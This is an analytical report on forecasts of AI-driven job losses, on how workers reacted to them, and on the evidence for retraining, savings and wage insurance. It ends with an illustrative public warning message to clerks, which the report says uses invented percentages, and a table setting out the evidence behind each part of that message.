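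Hartley and colleagues found that each extra ten hours a week of AI use was associated with a 3.2-point higher expected chance of losing one's job, even among people in the same broad occupation. Users who feared losing their jobs were more likely than others to use AI for programming or mathematics, and less likely to use it for writing. The researchers think people learn what AI can replace by watching it do central parts of their work. Alternatively, firms under pressure to cut costs may both push their staff to use AI and make them fear for their jobs.

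Workers who used AI in their jobs put the risk at 25 per cent on average, compared with 18 per cent for those who did not. If experience is the main source of fear, the executives may have had less influence than their headlines suggest, but using AI at work cannot explain the fear of workers who don't use it there. They may have formed their view from the news, from colleagues or from trying a chatbot at home. The survey does not distinguish between these sources.

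According to 凤凰网科技, the consultancy EY-Parthenon found that the share of chief executives who expected investment in AI to cause large job cuts also fell, from about 46 per cent in January 2025 to 20 per cent in May 2026. Much of this fall probably came before Altman's speech at the end of that month, so he may have been following business opinion as much as leading it.

### People who left before they had to

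Hartley and colleagues did not ask whether frightened workers had saved money or trained. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) summarises interviews with some people who changed their lives, which the Guardian and Canada's Globe and Mail published in autumn 2026. A software engineer had joined a police force because AI had taken the thinking and fun out of coding, and because corporate work no longer felt secure. A public relations worker had left to study comparative literature, and a marketing specialist in Toronto had co-founded a business that repairs glass doors and windows.

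These are anecdotes, and the Guardian said they were not evidence of an exodus. Several people also had other reasons to leave. The public relations worker described burnout, and a graphic designer who became a personal trainer left in 2023, two years before Amodei's interview. The people in the article mostly described what AI had already done to their work and did not mention an executive's forecast, which fits the link between fear of AI and use of it.

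It is also unclear whether they prepared well. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of software developers will grow by 10 per cent between 2025 and 2035, and their median pay was about $136,000 in 2025. So the engineer may have given up a good income to avoid a loss that would never have happened. But official projections rely on past trends, and he may prefer police work. The marketing specialist hedged differently, by using an AI coding tool to do much of his new firm's administration.

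In a late 2025 survey of over 3,000 North American professionals by the jobs site FlexJobs, more than 60 per cent said they would consider moving to a skilled trade for greater stability. The figure does not measure how many have enrolled in a trade course.

### What governments and employers did

The steps most clearly linked to Amodei's warnings came from his own company. In June 2026 Anthropic pledged $200 million for research on AI's economic effects, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026). Anthropic (2026) also published a policy framework that ties its measures to the unemployment rate. At about 5 per cent, it recommends wage insurance for people who take lower-paid work, tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff, and training grants. At about 10 per cent, it adds automatic extensions of unemployment benefits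 and rules to slow displacement.

Triggers of this kind would give a government a rule agreed in advance, which the Valencia committee lacked. But unemployment can rise late, and graduates who stay in education because they cannot find a first job do not count as unemployed. The framework therefore recommends watching wages and labour force participation too. It also proposes investment accounts for all working-age adults. These take years to grow, so they would have to start before any disruption was visible, without waiting for a trigger.

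These are all proposals, and Amodei's account suggests that the US government had done little of what he wanted for workers. In June 2026, a year after his first warning, he was still asking it to expand its statistics on AI and jobs. His framework mentions one federal step in the right direction, investment accounts for newborns, but does not connect it with his warnings. The accounts will not help anyone who loses a job this decade. The California, New York and Illinois laws that he says Anthropic supported concern the safety of AI models.

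He did think policymakers had become more willing to act, but for a different reason. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released in 2026, had shown that AI could threaten computer security. Officials responded to a danger they could see, much as Pinellas residents evacuated for Hurricane Milton after watching Helene flood their county. Nobody has yet seen a comparable demonstration of mass job loss.

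Employers' most visible measures were job cuts. Coinbase, Block, Pinterest and Shopify tied restructuring to AI, and Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people while planning to spend at least $125 billion on AI equipment. It is hard to know how many of these cuts AI caused. Fortune's *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (2026) reports Altman's view that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that AI had become a convenient explanation for layoffs and that layoffs also help pay for AI.

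Job cuts may prepare a firm for competition, but they don't prepare its staff. There is also little reason to attribute the cuts to Amodei's warning. When Axios published his interview, it was already asking its own managers to justify any new post that AI might fill, and in the experiment with American and British managers, a frightening video about job losses made them less keen on AI. Training would be better evidence of preparation. The Boston Fed's survey, conducted before the warnings, found that about one worker in ten could adapt to AI only with training, and that few of those workers had received any.

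### Why nobody can score the forecast yet

Amodei's period of one to five years runs from May 2026 to May 2030. American unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June 2026, so the earliest date has passed without the harm he described, but most of the period remains. He also said "could" and gave no probability, so he would not strictly be proved wrong if the harm had not occurred by 2030. A clerk who wanted to apply the cost-loss rule would need a probability, such as a 30 per cent chance that employment in junior accounting will halve by 2030.

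Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, has made a forecast that people can check sooner than Amodei's. In July 2026 he wrote that AI had not yet significantly affected the American labour market, and that he did not expect it to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, presents this as a conflict with Amodei, but the two forecasts are compatible if large job losses come after the middle of 2027.

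Most other evidence also shows little effect so far. Hartley and colleagues compared occupations that were more and less exposed to AI, before and after ChatGPT's release. Where they predicted AI use to be ten percentage points higher, job advertisements fell by 2.7 per cent more, with a margin of error from a fall of about 8 per cent to a rise of about 3 per cent. They found no detectable rise in layoffs. With a different measure of exposure, which Anthropic built largely from how people use Claude, advertisements fell by a statistically significant 11 per cent. They distrust that result because firms that were already struggling may adopt AI faster.

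Their advertisement data end in February 2025, three months before Amodei spoke, and their layoff data end that November, so the results cannot show the effects of 2026's AI systems. The Yale Budget Lab, using data up to March 2026, found no meaningful change in the mix of occupations or the length of unemployment among highly exposed workers.

The evidence is less comforting for young workers, the people Amodei was talking about. Hartley and colleagues cite *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that AI had reduced employment, particularly among younger workers. McCrory also saw weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs, although unemployment among exposed workers as a whole had not risen relative to other workers. Employers could produce this pattern by hiring fewer beginners and keeping the staff they have. They might do so because AI already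 does the work, or because they expect it to, like the Swiss firms that planned to cut apprenticeships.

None of this comes close to the loss of half of entry-level jobs, but AI kept improving while economists measured its effects. In February 2026 Shumer told readers to use the best model available, naming Claude Opus 4.6, and by June Anthropic had released the more powerful Claude Fable 5. Amodei pointed out in his June essay that four years earlier AI could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that it now did most of the programming at the leading AI firms. Employers need time to reorganise around each new system, so the figures for any month mostly reflect what older systems could do.

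Governments therefore have to decide before they know the answer. Tawil, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, notes that forecasts diverge because they depend on how fast AI improves, how quickly firms adopt it and how well workers adapt. Tawil adds that many people see the next few years as the critical time to plan. Amodei's forecast will remain unresolved during those years.

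## Retraining as the recommended action: whether it works and how a warning could say so

Warnings about AI and jobs often recommend retraining, which Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* calls the most popular policy for dealing with job losses from AI. Emergency managers can tell people on a low coast to drive inland because this clearly keeps them away from the storm surge, but it is much less certain that retraining works.

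### What American trainees gained

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, studied people who trained between 2012 and 2023 through the main US public scheme, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, or its predecessor. The scheme pays for courses in subjects such as nursing or data analysis, mostly for people who have low incomes or have lost their jobs.

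The researchers rated occupations by how well machine learning could do their tasks, and called the upper half "exposed". Office clerks, cashiers and customer service representatives were near the top. They then matched each trainee with someone who had received only help with job search, had left the programme in the same year, and came from the same broad occupational group with a similar level of exposure. They also matched the pairs as closely as possible on age, sex, education and location.

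Over the three quarters after their courses, trainees from exposed occupations earned about $1,470 (roughly 14 per cent) more per quarter than their matches. That gain was about 25 per cent smaller than that of trainees from less exposed occupations. Trainees who aimed for an AI-intensive occupation gained about $1,040, 29 per cent less than the $1,470. The researchers describe this as a comparison with more general training, but the $1,470 seems to be an average for all exposed trainees, so the true gap may be wider.

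An "AI-intensive" occupation here is one with many tasks that AI could do. A clerk who trains for a different office job may be training for such an occupation, even if she never uses an AI system. The study suggests that exposed workers gain more by training for work that AI is less able to do. It doesn't show that courses in using AI pay badly.

The finding that 25 to 40 per cent of occupations are "AI retrainable" means that people who left those occupations earned more by moving into more AI-intensive work. It does not count gains from moving into other kinds of work, such as when a clerk doubles her pay by becoming a nurse, so workers in the other 60 to 75 per cent of occupations may still be able to earn more by retraining.

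People asked for training and caseworkers decided who got it, so this was not a randomised trial. Hyman and colleagues argue that the caseworkers' decisions added an element of chance, but a good caseworker may pick the people most likely to succeed. Members of each pair had earned similar amounts beforehand, even though the researchers did not match them on earnings. That is reassuring, but past earnings don't measure determination or show whether someone already had an employer in mind.

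### Why randomised trials show smaller gains

Anthropic's review, by the independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff, combined 56 randomised American studies. Offering someone a training place cost about $13,000 and raised their chance of employment by two to three percentage points and their earnings by about $1,000 a year. The government recovered more than half of the cost through extra taxes and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly broke even overall. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), a separate review of 40 programmes, found a similar increase of 2.6 percentage points in the chance of finding a job.

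A gain of $1,470 a quarter is nearly $6,000 a year, about six times the average in the trials. The gap is partly because the trial averages include people who were offered a place but never attended. The gains in the New York study also came mostly from its latest years, when employers were unusually short of staff, and trainees may still have differed in some ways from the people they were matched with. The trials are the better guide to what a government would achieve by offering training.

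Some kinds of training do much better. Programmes that work with employers in a growing industry and place people directly in jobs there have produced gains several times larger, though attempts to copy them have often failed. Jacobs and Canedy (2026) found in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* that apprenticeships had the best outcomes in the public scheme. Only about 2 per cent of the scheme's training in 2023–24 involved an apprenticeship.

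Counselling may be a safer recommendation than a training course. Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, describes a national randomised evaluation of the scheme's predecessor, in which intensive one-to-one counselling improved employment and earnings but training had no positive effect within 30 months.

Most of this evidence also concerns people who were already out of work. In Jacobs and Canedy's records, 84 per cent were unemployed when they entered the scheme, whereas a warning is meant to get people to train while they still have a job. *Informing Employees in Small and Medium Sized Firms about Training* (van den Berg, Dauth and colleagues, 2020) summarises European studies of employed workers, which had mixed results. In a Dutch trial, vouchers led low-skilled workers to train more but did not change their wages. A German study without random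 assignment found that subsidised training gave low-skilled employees 30 more days of employment and 6 per cent higher earnings over three years.

A clerk might therefore do better to delay retraining until she knows which skills employers want. But if AI displaces many clerks at once, waiting would leave her looking for a course and a job at the same time as the others.

### Whether past results apply to stronger AI

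The New York data end in 2023, and the main exposure scores date from 2017. Legal workers, many of them paralegals, ranked as the most "AI retrainable" group because they earned more after moving into work even more exposed to AI. AI can now do far more of that work, so the same move might take a paralegal from one shrinking occupation to another.

Jacobs and Canedy's 23 million records, from 2017 to 2023, show that the scheme seldom moved people into work less exposed to earlier automation. Only about 5 per cent of participants received any retraining, and 45 per cent returned to the same industry. The researchers measured how routine people's work was, which made sense for the software of those years. But a worker who counted as a success for moving to less routine work may have become more exposed to AI.

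How much training pays also depends on the labour market. If it pays best when employers are short of staff, it will pay less after mass layoffs. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier review of more than 200 evaluations suggested the opposite, so the question is unsettled. Even a good trial can't show what happens when everyone follows the same advice. If 1,000 clerks train for 200 vacancies in medical billing, at least 800 will have to find other work.

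Budgets also limit how many people can be retrained. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US, a new bipartisan nonprofit, is starting with more than $500 million for education and training. At $13,000 a place, $500 million would train about 38,000 people. Roodman and Massenkoff concluded that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) goes further and accepts that retraining and job matching may not restore full employment if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour.

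There is little evidence yet on courses in AI itself. Oduro and Akanegbu (2026), in *(404) Job Not Found*, describe American workers who took online courses and bootcamps to get a foot in the door but found short-term, low-wage work. Their brief doesn't show how those workers would have done without the courses. Randomised trials are under way. *Using Generative AI Well* (2026), which gives Swiss school pupils brief training before they apply for apprenticeships, runs until the end of 2028. *Making Workers AI Ready* (2026) tests ways of encouraging workers to adopt AI and is due to end in May 2027.

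### Saying yes and signing up

In a poll of 3,048 Americans earning under $50,000 a year, 86 per cent said they would take part in free training (Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs*). The polling firm HarrisX ran the poll in October and November 2025 with Merit America, a nonprofit that provides such training.

Some of these people can already get free training. The public scheme gives vouchers to about 200,000 people a year, little more than one in every thousand American workers. But the vouchers cost only about $500 million in total and caseworkers ration them, so the small number of recipients doesn't prove that the other respondents were insincere.

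Workers are much less enthusiastic about training when asked what they would pay for it. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports on a New York Fed survey from November 2025, in which 38 per cent of workers considered AI training important to them and 15.9 per cent had an employer who offered any. Workers without access said what share of their salary they would give up for an otherwise identical job with extensive AI training. The average was 11.4 per cent, raised by a minority who would give up much more, but 61 per cent would give up nothing. A lasting pay cut is a high price for training, so many of that 61 per cent might still accept a free course.

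Van den Berg and colleagues tested what people do when they learn that help is available. In June 2014 they mailed a brochure to 10,000 randomly chosen German employees of small and medium-sized firms. It described the benefits of lifelong learning and explained WeGebAU, a public subsidy that paid up to half the cost of a course for workers under 45 and up to three-quarters for older ones. The researchers tracked use of the subsidy in official records until the end of 2015, and telephoned about 2,000 people from the brochure and comparison groups to ask about other training.

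| Outcome | Under 45, no brochure | Under 45, brochure | 45 and over, no brochure | 45 and over, brochure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew about the subsidy | 21% | 59% | 27% | 65% |
| Used the subsidy | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Took any training (survey) | 43% | 50% | 49% | 49% |

The brochure more than doubled awareness of the subsidy but had no detectable effect on its use. Among younger workers, the samples were large enough to rule out an increase in use of more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Lack of information was evidently not the main obstacle. To use the subsidy, a worker needed a certified course lasting at least four weeks, an employer willing to release them on full pay, and a caseworker's approval.

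Younger workers did take more training of other kinds. The estimated increase was seven points, but it is imprecise (the margin of error runs from about 1 to 13) and based on what people told an interviewer. Still, reported training is better evidence of preparation than a stated plan. The brochure that produced the increase promised better career prospects and more self-confidence, and did not mention machines taking jobs.

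The increase was larger among younger workers who expected to leave their employer within a year. In that group, the share who trained was 48 per cent with the brochure and 30 per cent without it. Protection motivation theory would predict this, since people who already feel threatened have more use for information about what to do. But the group had only 137 people, and the researchers examined many groups, so the result may be due to chance.

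Older workers did not train more. Among those who had not trained recently, 36 per cent of brochure recipients said that training took too much time, compared with 17 per cent of the others. Learning more about training may have reminded them how much time it takes. In a similar German experiment, Görlitz and Tamm (2016) told employees about a voucher during a telephone survey. This raised their knowledge of the voucher but not their use of vouchers or their participation in training of any kind.

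### Other actions a warning could recommend

Savings help a clerk who loses her job for any reason, and if she keeps her job, she still has the money. Saving therefore costs her little, and under the cost-loss rule even a small risk of job loss can justify it. But saving is hard on a low income, and about two-thirds of the workers in the HarrisX poll earned less than $35,000 a year.

Learning to use AI in one's present job is also cheap, at least where the employer allows it. In the New York Fed's survey, 37 per cent of workers said their workplace offered no AI tools, and another 11 per cent said their employer prohibited them. Among those who had used AI at work, about 66 per cent said it made them more productive. No experiment reviewed here tested whether learning to use AI makes a clerk's job safer.

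Workers can deal with some of these obstacles by bargaining together. German employees needed their employer's agreement to use WeGebAU, and a single clerk has little power to insist on it. A union could negotiate for the whole department, and notice of new software would give its members a date to prepare for. None of the studies of messages measured whether such bargaining reduced workers' losses.

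Some losses are too large or too widespread for workers to prevent or insure against alone. A private insurer can cover house fires because few houses burn in any one year, but if AI displaced a million clerks in the same year, their insurer would have to pay them all at once. A government can spread that cost over many years and taxpayers. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out a costed plan for protecting workers from AI disruption.

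A related policy, wage insurance, pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. The United States has tried it in a programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Jacobs and Canedy cite recent evidence that the wage insurance may have raised employment and long-term earnings. But in a study Jacobs describes, participants in the programme as a whole were less likely to be employed than similar workers outside it, even after four years. Wage insurance also doesn't require anyone to guess which occupation will be safe.

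Governments can make some of these changes before they know who is right about AI. According to *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026), Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser, argues that countries will not regret using this moment to fix long-standing weaknesses in how young people move from education to work. Her argument is persuasive for reforms that would be worth their cost whatever happens with AI, but it doesn't settle whether to pay for measures that are useful only after a large shock.

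### A worked example

A public agency could combine the useful parts of the two imaginary statements about accounts departments, the executive's warning and the economist's reassurance. The following message is an untested illustration with invented percentages.

> From the state labor department: If you process invoices, payments or payroll, AI may take over much of your work. Of every 100 people in these jobs in our state, we expect between 10 and 30 to lose them because of AI by the end of 2029. Most will keep their jobs. We will update this estimate every six months. By the end of next month, book a meeting with an adviser at your nearest American Job Center. It is free, and you can go while you are still employed. Ask which local employers are hiring and which courses they recruit from. If you qualify for a course, we will pay the fees, but you may lose some pay or free time. A course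 does not guarantee a job. In past trials, for every 100 people offered training, two or three more were in work than would have been without the offer. Courses run with employers have sometimes done much better. If you can, put some money aside each month. To book a meeting, call the number below.

The percentage refers to people with the reader's kind of job, so she can use it as a rough estimate of her own risk. The clerk whose course was worth taking above a 15 per cent chance of losing her job can't decide about it from a range of 10 to 30 per cent. She can decide about the meeting more easily. If it costs her 100 in lost pay and would save her 2,000 if her job went, it is worth attending at any chance above 5 per cent, which is below the whole range. Because the department has promised to update the estimate, it can raise or lower it later without seeming to contradict itself.

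Most parts of the message have some experimental support, though much of it comes from other hazards.

| Part of the message | Closest evidence | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Official source | Flood videos in Mozambique raised intentions more when officials spoke than when flood victims did | Almost 40% of German workers did not want courses from the employment agency |
| Who is affected | Scores for their own occupations raised German workers' plans to train | The scores did not make them more likely to accept information about courses |
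| Probability | Students who saw the chance of frost made better decisions about salting roads | The stakes were small, and the experiment did not test a wide range like this one |
| Date | None in favour of a near date | Americans generally worried no more about 2026 than about 2060 |
| One first step | Fear appeals worked better on average when they recommended a single act | The figures come from different experiments |
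| What the action achieves | Fear appeals that included such information had larger effects on average | Explanations lowered Americans' intentions to protect their homes from floods |
| Cost and where to get help | The brochure that van den Berg and colleagues mailed led younger workers to take more training | They did not use the subsidy it advertised |

The sentence about past trials is the riskiest, because an honest account of retraining may convince a clerk that it isn't worth the trouble. An evacuation order can truthfully promise that leaving will keep people away from the water. Omitting the sentence might lead more workers to enrol, including in courses that don't lead to jobs. A labour department could measure the effect by randomly assigning workers to receive the message with or without that sentence, then counting how many in each group book a meeting, finish a course and are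 in work two years later.
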